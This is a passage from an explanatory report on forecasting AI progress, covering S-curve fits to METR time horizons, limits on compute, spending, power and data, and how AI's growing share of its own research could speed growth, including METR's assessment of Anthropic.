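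*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the Pennsylvania forecast first in a mock hall of fame of misidentified S-curves, also called sigmoids. Second are official forecasts that solar installations would level off, made year after year while installations kept growing, and third are United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. The examples show how easily forecasters call the end of a trend too soon, but a list of mistakes can't show how often they are right. For example, someone who predicted in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would soon double more slowly was right.

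### What the forecast got right

Ge and colleagues claimed less than their curve suggests. They wrote that they aimed only to show how fragile existing forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous one, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. That narrower claim holds up, because nobody can rule out an S-curve that is halfway to its ceiling when the newest measurement can be wrong by a factor of two. Nobody could rule one out from METR's data in February 2026. The plateau did not arrive, but this does not show that anyone could have ruled it out from the data.

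They presented it less carefully. The preprint's title asked whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially. The title of *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, states that they are not, although data too weak to establish exponential growth are also too weak to rule it out. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

Separating reasoning from base ability was a good idea, and Epoch AI also got its best predictions on most measures when it treated reasoning models separately. The mistake was to assume that one year of reasoning models was enough to tell how much further they could improve.

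Later estimates of the ceiling have been much higher. *AGI Progress Journal*, an online log of AI results, fitted a logistic curve after METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and got a ceiling of about 17 days. That is 136 hours counting eight-hour workdays, or 408 counting full days, so a few months of new data raised the ceiling at least thirtyfold. The log is a weak source, but a jump like this is the instability METR warned about.

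Another possibility in the log is that 17 days is the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, not a limit on AI. Every set of tasks has a longest one, so a model that solves nearly all of them could be slightly or enormously better than the set can measure. If METR stopped adding longer tasks, its graph would flatten even if AI kept improving.

### Can a series of S-curves make a long exponential?

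Ge and colleagues' main warning was that progress would stop without new methods. They supported it with a theorem about technologies whose performance is the product of several components. Suppose there are k components, each following an S-curve, with inflection points spaced evenly in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is the standard S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and α is the time between inflection points, which must be at least 2 in the theorem's units. Before any component levels off, each grows like eˣ, so the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, the product is roughly

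f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The logarithmic growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. This rate is in effect the number of components still growing. After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

If a technology's performance is the product of three components that each double every year, it improves eightfold a year. The rate falls to fourfold when the first component levels off and to twofold when the second does, and progress stops when the third does. Growth from a fixed set of components therefore slows over time. To keep it steadily exponential, a new component has to start growing whenever an old one levels off.

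The plateau in the theorem follows from the assumption that there are only k components. Ge and colleagues say the same about the plateau in their forecast. Whether AI will plateau depends on whether researchers find another advance as large as reasoning, which Ge and colleagues leave to experts in the field to judge.

In 1975, Moore predicted that growth in chips would slow because one of three factors that multiply together was nearly used up, which fits the theorem well. New methods later kept computers improving and made DNA sequencing improve faster. METR's trend has accelerated, which a fixed set of components can't explain, so AI must also have gained at least one new source of growth.

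Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, followed 14 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors and printers. They found that performance improved in jumps separated by plateaus, as in Sood's later "step and wait" model, rather than along the smooth S-curve of management textbooks. Because new methods can arrive late, what looks to a forecaster like the end of improvement may turn out to be a pause.

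The account is also too flexible. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, so five curves have fifteen, enough to fit almost any record of progress after the fact. The fit describes methods that have already arrived, but the forecast depends on when the next one will arrive, which the fit can't predict.

### Forecasting without knowing the cause

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes that people who don't trust any model of AI progress should assume by default that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This rule, known as Lindy's law, follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If AI's trend began in 2019, it is seven years old. It will end within two years only if more than seven-ninths of its life is already over, and the chance of that is two-ninths, or 22%. The chance that it lasts at least another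 seven years is one half.

The rule's estimate depends on when the trend began. If the current trend started with reasoning models in September 2024, it is a little over two years old, and the chance that it ends within two more is 47%. The rule would also have done badly with sequencing. In July 2011 the rapid fall in costs had lasted 45 months, so the rule would have given even odds that it would last another 45 months, but it was already ending.

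The essay argues for starting from the causes of a trend, with the airspeed record as its example. Each kind of engine, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, improved until it neared its limits and a better one took over. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. A good engineer could have worked out how fast a ramjet can go, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop its successor, but neither could have learned this from the earlier speed records.

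## Which of AI's inputs could run short?

A technology may improve at a steady exponential rate only because people keep putting more money, staff or equipment into it. Suppose a company doubles the speed of its product every year, but needs 20% more researchers each year to do it. On a logarithmic graph, the speed rises in a straight line, which doesn't show the growing number of researchers. The line will bend when the company can no longer hire enough people. Forecasters can't see that coming from the trend alone, but they may if they also look at the inputs.

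### Chips needed ever more research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = yearly growth rate / effective number of researchers

They used a constant growth rate of 35% a year for 1971 to 2014, which is the logarithmic rate of a two-year doubling. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then dividing by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate what share of the research concerned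 semiconductors.

Research effort grew by 6.8% a year on this measure while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity halved about every ten years. The size of the fall depends heavily on whose spending is counted. The narrowest count of the industry gives an 8-fold fall, and counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a 352-fold fall, because Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that if they missed some early spending, they have overstated the decline. But every version shows a large fall, and they found declines in crop breeding and medicine too.

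The main criticism concerns the baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asks why anyone should expect a fixed number of researchers to produce constant exponential growth. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling added far more transistors than the first. Research productivity rose if measured by transistors added instead of percentage growth. A two-year doubling from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so each researcher was adding roughly 165,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the start.

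Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition is a convention and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That is the question a forecaster needs answered, because the forecast extrapolates exponential growth.

A second weakness is that the figures record what the industry spent, which may be more than it needed to spend. They don't show how fast chips would have improved if research had stopped growing. A standard economic model of research gives one answer:

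growth rate of A = constant × S^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology and S is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If S grows steadily at a rate s, A settles into exponential growth at a rate of (λ/β) × s. If S then stops growing, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls, halving after 1/(λ × s) years.

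With λ = 1 and s = 0.068, that is about 15 years. If chipmakers had held their research effort constant, the doubling time would have taken that long to rise from two years to four. Progress slows sooner if the input was growing faster before it leveled off. For an input that has been growing fourfold a year, s is 1.39 and the same slowdown takes less than nine months.

### How fast are AI's inputs growing?

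Research effort on chips took 43 years to grow 18-fold. The cost of training a leading AI model grows 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and at that rate it grows 18-fold in about two years and four months.

Much of that money buys compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. All the growth rates in the table are Epoch AI's estimates.

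| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a leading language model | 5-fold since 2020 | 5 months | To about 2030 if companies pay for it |
| Length of a training run | 1.4-fold since 2020 | 25 months | To about 2027 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold since 2024 | 9 months | Depends on spending and factories |
| Capital spending of five large data-centre owners | 1.7-fold since 2023 | 16 months | Cash flow covers it to about late 2026 |
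| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold since 2023 | 21 months | No estimated end |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | 3-fold, 2023–2025 | 7 to 8 months | Slower growth likely by 2027 |
| Text on the indexed web | 1.07-fold, forecast to 2030 | 10 years | Stock could limit training from about 2029 |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.6-fold | 18 months | No estimated end |

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined the physical limits on **training compute**. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was most likely to be the first limit, followed by chip production. The largest run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reaching that level would require a 400-fold increase. This would take less than four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, but six and a half if it grows 2.5-fold a year,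 the rate at which the supply of new chips is growing. The fivefold trend is less certain than it was, because companies have released little information about the compute behind their best models since early 2025.

Longer **training runs** have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. A company does better to wait for improved methods and chips than to train for more than about nine months. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will slow from fivefold to 3.6-fold unless companies use more chips to make up the difference.

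The leading companies have also grown faster than the **chip supply** by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. If their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the world's kept tripling, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply, whose growth has slowed. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

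### Who pays, and how long does building take?

**Capital spending** at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 70% a year up to early 2026, while the cash from their operations grew by 23%. In June, Epoch AI projected that spending would exceed this cash around the third quarter. All five companies are profitable and can keep increasing their spending after that by borrowing or selling shares, but further growth will then depend on what lenders and shareholders expect from AI.

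Analysts expect spending by the large data-centre companies to level off soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* projects that it will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay near that level until 2030.

If chips keep offering 49% more performance per dollar each year, keeping compute growing fourfold a year would require spending to grow 2.7-fold a year once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of what the world economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop without that speedup, because even flat spending adds chips to the stock every year.

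*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that without such a commercial success, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029. It argues that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. That date is plausible, because training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and improvements in chips alone, at 49% a year, would take 23 years to produce the same growth.

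Construction times could slow the growth of computing power even if companies have enough money. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. At $300 billion, chipmakers would need new factories, which take four to five years. Investors who want to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next have to wait longer each time. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips is delayed from about 2030 to about 2035.

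That slowdown has not shown up yet. The forecast started from OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But the longest delays in the estimate apply to projects several times larger than any finished so far, so the argument has not yet been properly tested.

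**Power** is mostly a problem of timing as well. In the 2024 forecast, a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run would need about 6 gigawatts, some 200 times the 27 megawatts used to train Meta's Llama 3.1. The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting enough of it to a few sites. Companies willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have them within three to five years of deciding to build.

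Recent building plans suggest that growth at the largest data centres will slow. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that Epoch uses as a unit. Meta plans to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger site before then, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months.

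### Text and researchers

The supply of **text** is growing far more slowly than anything else AI uses, but developers started with a large reserve. The 2024 forecast put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words. Allowing for images, video and repeated use of the same material, it estimated that the data available by 2030 would support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from the largest known run, companies would reach the low end in three years and the high end in eight.

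The range is wide partly because compute rises faster than data. Training compute is proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, so if both grow at the same rate, a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much data. Models can also generate their own training data, which works best where a computer can check the answers. A shortage of human-written text would therefore probably slow some abilities much more than others.

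**Researchers** may matter more than the focus on chips suggests. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the output of AI papers and patents had doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. They explained the difference with a formula:

output = constant × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

The exponents come from the accounts of research organisations, where pay makes up about 80% of value added. If the formula held for AI companies today, a fivefold increase in compute with the same staff would raise output by only 38%.

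That probably understates the value of compute. The benchmarks in their data improved with doubling times of two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers grew, and companies that train leading models buy far more computing power than an ordinary laboratory. The formula still shows how a slowly growing workforce could hold back progress even when chips are plentiful, leaving aside how far AI itself can relieve the shortage of workers.

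### What would slower chips do to AI?

Semiconductors are both a precedent for AI and one of its inputs, so a slowdown in chips would matter for both reasons. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

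A longer comparison gives the same rate, and it is better evidence of a trend than three years with one big jump. Nvidia's GB300, which buyers began to receive in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, a gain of 49% a year. The measure adjusts for the length of the numbers a chip works with, so the gain doesn't come from switching to shorter ones.

Part of a chip's price is profit, so stronger competition could make computing cheaper without better technology, as with Illumina and sequencing. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times the average performance per dollar, partly because Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Even a 2.5-fold drop in price would equal only a little over two years of progress at the current rate, and it could happen only once.

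Growth in training cost and chip performance together explains the growth in training compute: 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measured. The table shows how training compute would grow under other assumptions. In the middle column, chips improve at half the logarithmic rate, which is 22% a year instead of 49%.

| Spending on a training run | Chips improve 49% a year | Chips improve 22% a year | Chips stop improving |
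|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 5.2-fold (doubles in 5.0 months) | 4.3-fold (5.7 months) | 3.5-fold (6.6 months) |
| Doubles every year | 3.0-fold (7.6 months) | 2.4-fold (9.3 months) | 2-fold (12 months) |
| Stays the same | 1.5-fold (21 months) | 1.2-fold (42 months) | No growth |

If chips stopped improving today but spending kept growing this fast, the doubling time would rise only from five months to less than seven. The end of Dennard scaling and the slow gains in transistor density are therefore poor reasons to expect AI to stall next year.

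They become much better reasons once spending levels off, because chips would then be the main remaining source of growth. If training compute grew only as fast as TSMC plans to increase transistor density, about 20% in three years, it would double about every 11 years. That is a pessimistic case, because performance per dollar has been rising much faster than density. Companies could also do more with the chips they had. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

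### Should forecasters extrapolate from time or from compute?

If compute growth is likely to slow, a forecaster has to decide whether to extend AI's trend along the calendar or along its inputs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the case for inputs. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assumed that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the standard model of research applies with experimental compute in place of researchers. Compute then helps twice, through larger training runs and through better algorithms:

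growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The exponents λ and β mean the same as before. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

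Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope for all models and benchmarks explained about 91% of the variation. The line flattened a little for the largest models. They call the evidence limited because it covers only two families and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

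They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, it would arrive seven years later than on the trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years later than on the trend instead of two.

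Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and growth drops to twofold, which halves its logarithmic rate. If only compute matters, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers help improve algorithms and OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its current pace. In that version, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%, so the doubling time becomes about 80% longer.

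| Assumption | If the doubling time was 7 months | If it was 3.6 months | Time from 27 hours to 170 hours, starting at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend follows the calendar | 7 months | 3.6 months | 10 months |
| Compute and staff both matter | 12.7 months | 6.5 months | 17 months |
| Only compute matters | 14 months | 7.2 months | 19 months |

A time horizon of 170 hours is about one working month. Starting from the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, the best models would reach 170 hours in the second half of 2027 if the trend continues at the same pace regardless of compute. They would reach it around the middle of 2028 if progress depends only on compute and compute growth halved immediately.

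In an online discussion of this kind of forecast, one participant took the opposing view that a straight line against time is the better model unless investment collapses or AI greatly speeds up research. They argued that someone who had tied chip progress to investment in 1990 would have made bad predictions. In a regression on data up to 2010, yearly revenue and investment predicted chip progress less well than time did. Cumulative investment did much better than the yearly figures, but still slightly worse than time.

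This regression is suggestive at best. It was an informal exercise with an AI-generated graph, and investment in chips grew so steadily that time and cumulative investment were bound to give similar fits. Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Errors in the investment figures could explain a small difference in fit. The participant also expected cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, but thought this would be because companies invested less once progress had slowed. If so, a close link between investment and progress wouldn't show which caused the other.

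Another participant asked why a moderate fall in investment wouldn't at least slow progress, if a large fall would break the trend. The best answer offered was that progress also depends on steps that must happen in sequence, and that many small influences push the trend up or down and roughly cancel out. That could explain why a trend continues through small changes in investment. It is less convincing for AI, where the expected change is from fourfold or fivefold growth to perhaps half that rate.

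Since 2025, time horizons have grown faster than the compute-based formula predicts. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, ε is about 0.45 and λ/β about 0.95, so the time horizon's logarithmic growth rate should be about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon should double in just under seven months, which matches METR's original trend. But METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, which would require compute to have grown about 14-fold a year, several times faster than any estimate for OpenAI.

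Reasoning models may explain the difference. Companies at first used little compute to train models to reason, so they could increase that part much faster than their total compute. They can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of the total. If this increase caused the recent speed-up, the speed-up will fade even if total compute keeps growing at the same rate. If better methods caused it instead, the time horizon depends less on compute than the formula assumes, and a slowdown in compute growth would slow its growth less.

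The experiments with Llama and Qwen compare models that differ mainly in compute, so they show that compute itself makes a difference, whereas the regression on chips shows only that two quantities rose together. A forecaster should therefore expect AI to slow somewhat if compute growth slows, but has little basis for saying by how much. The calendar trend is a reasonable guide for the next year or two, while companies can still raise spending and take a larger share of the world's chips. It becomes much riskier around 2028 to 2030, when, by several of these estimates, companies will be running out of room to do so.

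## Does AI's help with its own research make the comparison fail?

People did the research that improved chips and DNA sequencing. AI now does part of the research that improves AI, which is the strongest argument against using the older technologies as a guide. If better AI finds further improvements sooner, the growth rate will rise, and a forecaster who assumes a constant growth rate will underestimate progress.

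Chips are a partial counterexample. Nobody can arrange billions of transistors by hand, so designers have long used computers to lay out circuits, simulate them and look for errors. Each generation of computers helped design the next. Yet the doubling time for the number of components on a chip lengthened from one year to two, and keeping it there took ever more research.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who asked what would happen if computers supplied all the labour behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of speed took two years, researchers running on the faster machines would need one year for the second, six months for the third, and so on. In the model, speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, but a less extreme version could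 still produce very fast progress.

### When does feedback make growth accelerate?

The standard model of research, which earlier showed how progress slows when research stops growing, also shows when this kind of feedback leads to acceleration:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ / A^β

Now A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. As before, S is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

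If AI does all the research, the effort is the computing power C that it runs on multiplied by its efficiency A. Putting C × A in place of S gives

growth rate of A = constant × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With computing power fixed, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this condition with a single number, the returns to research, which is how many times the technology doubles when the total research done on it doubles. In this model the returns equal λ/β, so growth speeds up if they are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

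Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. Two AI researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four need 4.5 months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over 1.1. Progress accelerates, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

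The table shows how long five doublings take if the first takes a month and λ is 1.

| Returns to research | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | 106 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

Progress can be fast at first even if it later slows. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. It guessed that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI did all the research, because the computing power used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

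### How large are the returns?

Most of the estimates below are Epoch AI's, as reported by Forethought. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The figure for chips follows from Bloom and colleagues' data, in which density grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%.

| Technology | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
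| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Chips | About 5 (2.6 to 7.2, depending on whose spending counts) |

Forethought considers the image-recognition estimate the most relevant of the software estimates, and its range runs from below 1 to above 1. Preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that the returns for language models were at least as high. But the image-recognition estimate is about the computing power needed to train a system, while the feedback depends mainly on the computing power needed to run one.

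The measurements behind these estimates are also weak. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, and any such error would carry over to the returns. It adds that most of the progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. Other kinds of software give little reason to expect a typical value for the returns. In a study Forethought cites, nearly half of algorithm families barely became more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average.

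### Why didn't the same feedback speed up Moore's law?

On these figures, chips had higher returns than AI software, so they should have been the better candidate for runaway growth. The difference is that computers did only some of the research on chips. The model can include people by splitting the effort between human work H and computer work:

S = H^(1 − a) × (C × A)^a

Here a is the computers' share. If a is 0.25, doubling what computers contribute raises total effort by 19%. With fixed computing power, growth can now keep accelerating only if a times the returns to research exceeds 1.

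Below that threshold, feedback raises the growth rate, but the rate stays constant over time. If the returns are 2 and the number of human researchers grows by 10% a year, the technology improves by 20% a year without any help from computers, by 30% with a share of 0.25, and by 60% with a share of 0.4. At a share of 0.5, growth keeps speeding up.

Moore's law is therefore what we would expect if computers supplied a modest and fairly stable share of the work. With returns of 5, the threshold would be a share of one fifth. The real threshold was probably higher, because Bloom and colleagues counted research spending but not computers' contribution, which makes the returns look too large. Chipmakers also had to build new factories for each generation of chips, and more design work would not have finished them sooner.

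The central estimate for image recognition, 1.4, puts the threshold for AI software at 71% of research automated. The top of the range puts it at 42%, and at the bottom even full automation isn't enough to reach the threshold. Chips are therefore a reasonable precedent while AI does a small part of its own research, but a poor one if that part gets large enough.

### What METR found at Anthropic

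Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the research AI is doing. The closest look so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

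METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This fits METR's overall estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, which applies only to well-specified tasks.

The measurement depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

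The size of the speed-up also depends on when the break is assumed to have happened. In figures Anthropic published in spring 2026, the trend rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5. If it came at the next version, Opus 4.6, the trend rose from 15.7 to 67.4, because very few models were left to fit the second line. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that the unreleased models make this reading hard to defend.

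METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but says this is very uncertain and thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Other causes have a recent precedent in 2024, when progress also sped up. Epoch AI notes that companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about that time.

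Outsiders can't check the 80%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing so much to AI, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information was redacted because it could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence isn't conclusive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

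Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

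The doubling time for chips never halved like this, but a doubled pace for AI wouldn't show that growth will keep accelerating. AI's share of the research could have risen to a new level below the threshold, and progress would then settle at a faster constant rate. The share could also have passed the threshold, or still be rising towards it. A forecaster would need to see the doubling time keep shrinking without faster growth in compute, and one year of data isn't enough to show that.

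### How much faster are researchers working?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If each contributed half of past growth and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

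Better software requires researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. After months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

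Other estimates are much lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up in labour at only about 1.55-fold, with low confidence. METR's randomised pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up, but it compared a newer model with an older one, so it can't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

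All of these figures except the pilot's predate the newest models, so they don't rule out a tenfold gain by October. But the only direct evidence for such a gain is what staff say about their own work, and people who use a tool all day can't easily tell how long the work would have taken without it.

### Compute, experiments and judgement

The limit on programs that run on many cores also applies to research. If a tenth of a researcher's former work still requires human judgement, AI can't speed up the whole by more than ten times, even if it does everything else instantly. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and models have done poorly at tasks such as designing evaluations. For a tenfold speed-up, such work could make up at most a tenth of what researchers used to do. But Anthropic's researchers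 told METR that they saw "signs of life" of more independent contributions, so the limit on the speed-up may be rising.

Experiments are a limit of another kind, because AI can propose ideas far faster than a company can test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

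If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but research compute is a separate input. Tadepalli argues that counting it reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. For example, if labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would get 55% of the credit, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

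The split of credit between labour and compute matters because a company can't expand its research compute as fast as it likes. If AI multiplies only labour and the number of experiments stays fixed, even full automation gives AI a share of 55%. With returns of 1.4, that is below the 71% threshold, and growth fades. Returns would have to be above 1.8 for growth to accelerate.

Forethought answers that the number of experiments isn't really fixed, because better software reduces the computing power each one needs. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computing power, the same hardware can run twice as many tests. This argument is persuasive for small experiments but less so for ideas that can be proven only in the largest models, because companies tend to use the saved computing power to make those models larger. Whether small experiments can replace large ones is probably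 the most important open question about the feedback, and Anthropic's evidence on its bottlenecks is redacted.

Training also takes time. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes an AI system to help produce a better one, which then works on the next. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year. Growth may still be faster than exponential, because each generation can bring a larger gain than the last, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. Forethought expects more efficient training to shorten the generation time, while Ord thinks it will reach some minimum.

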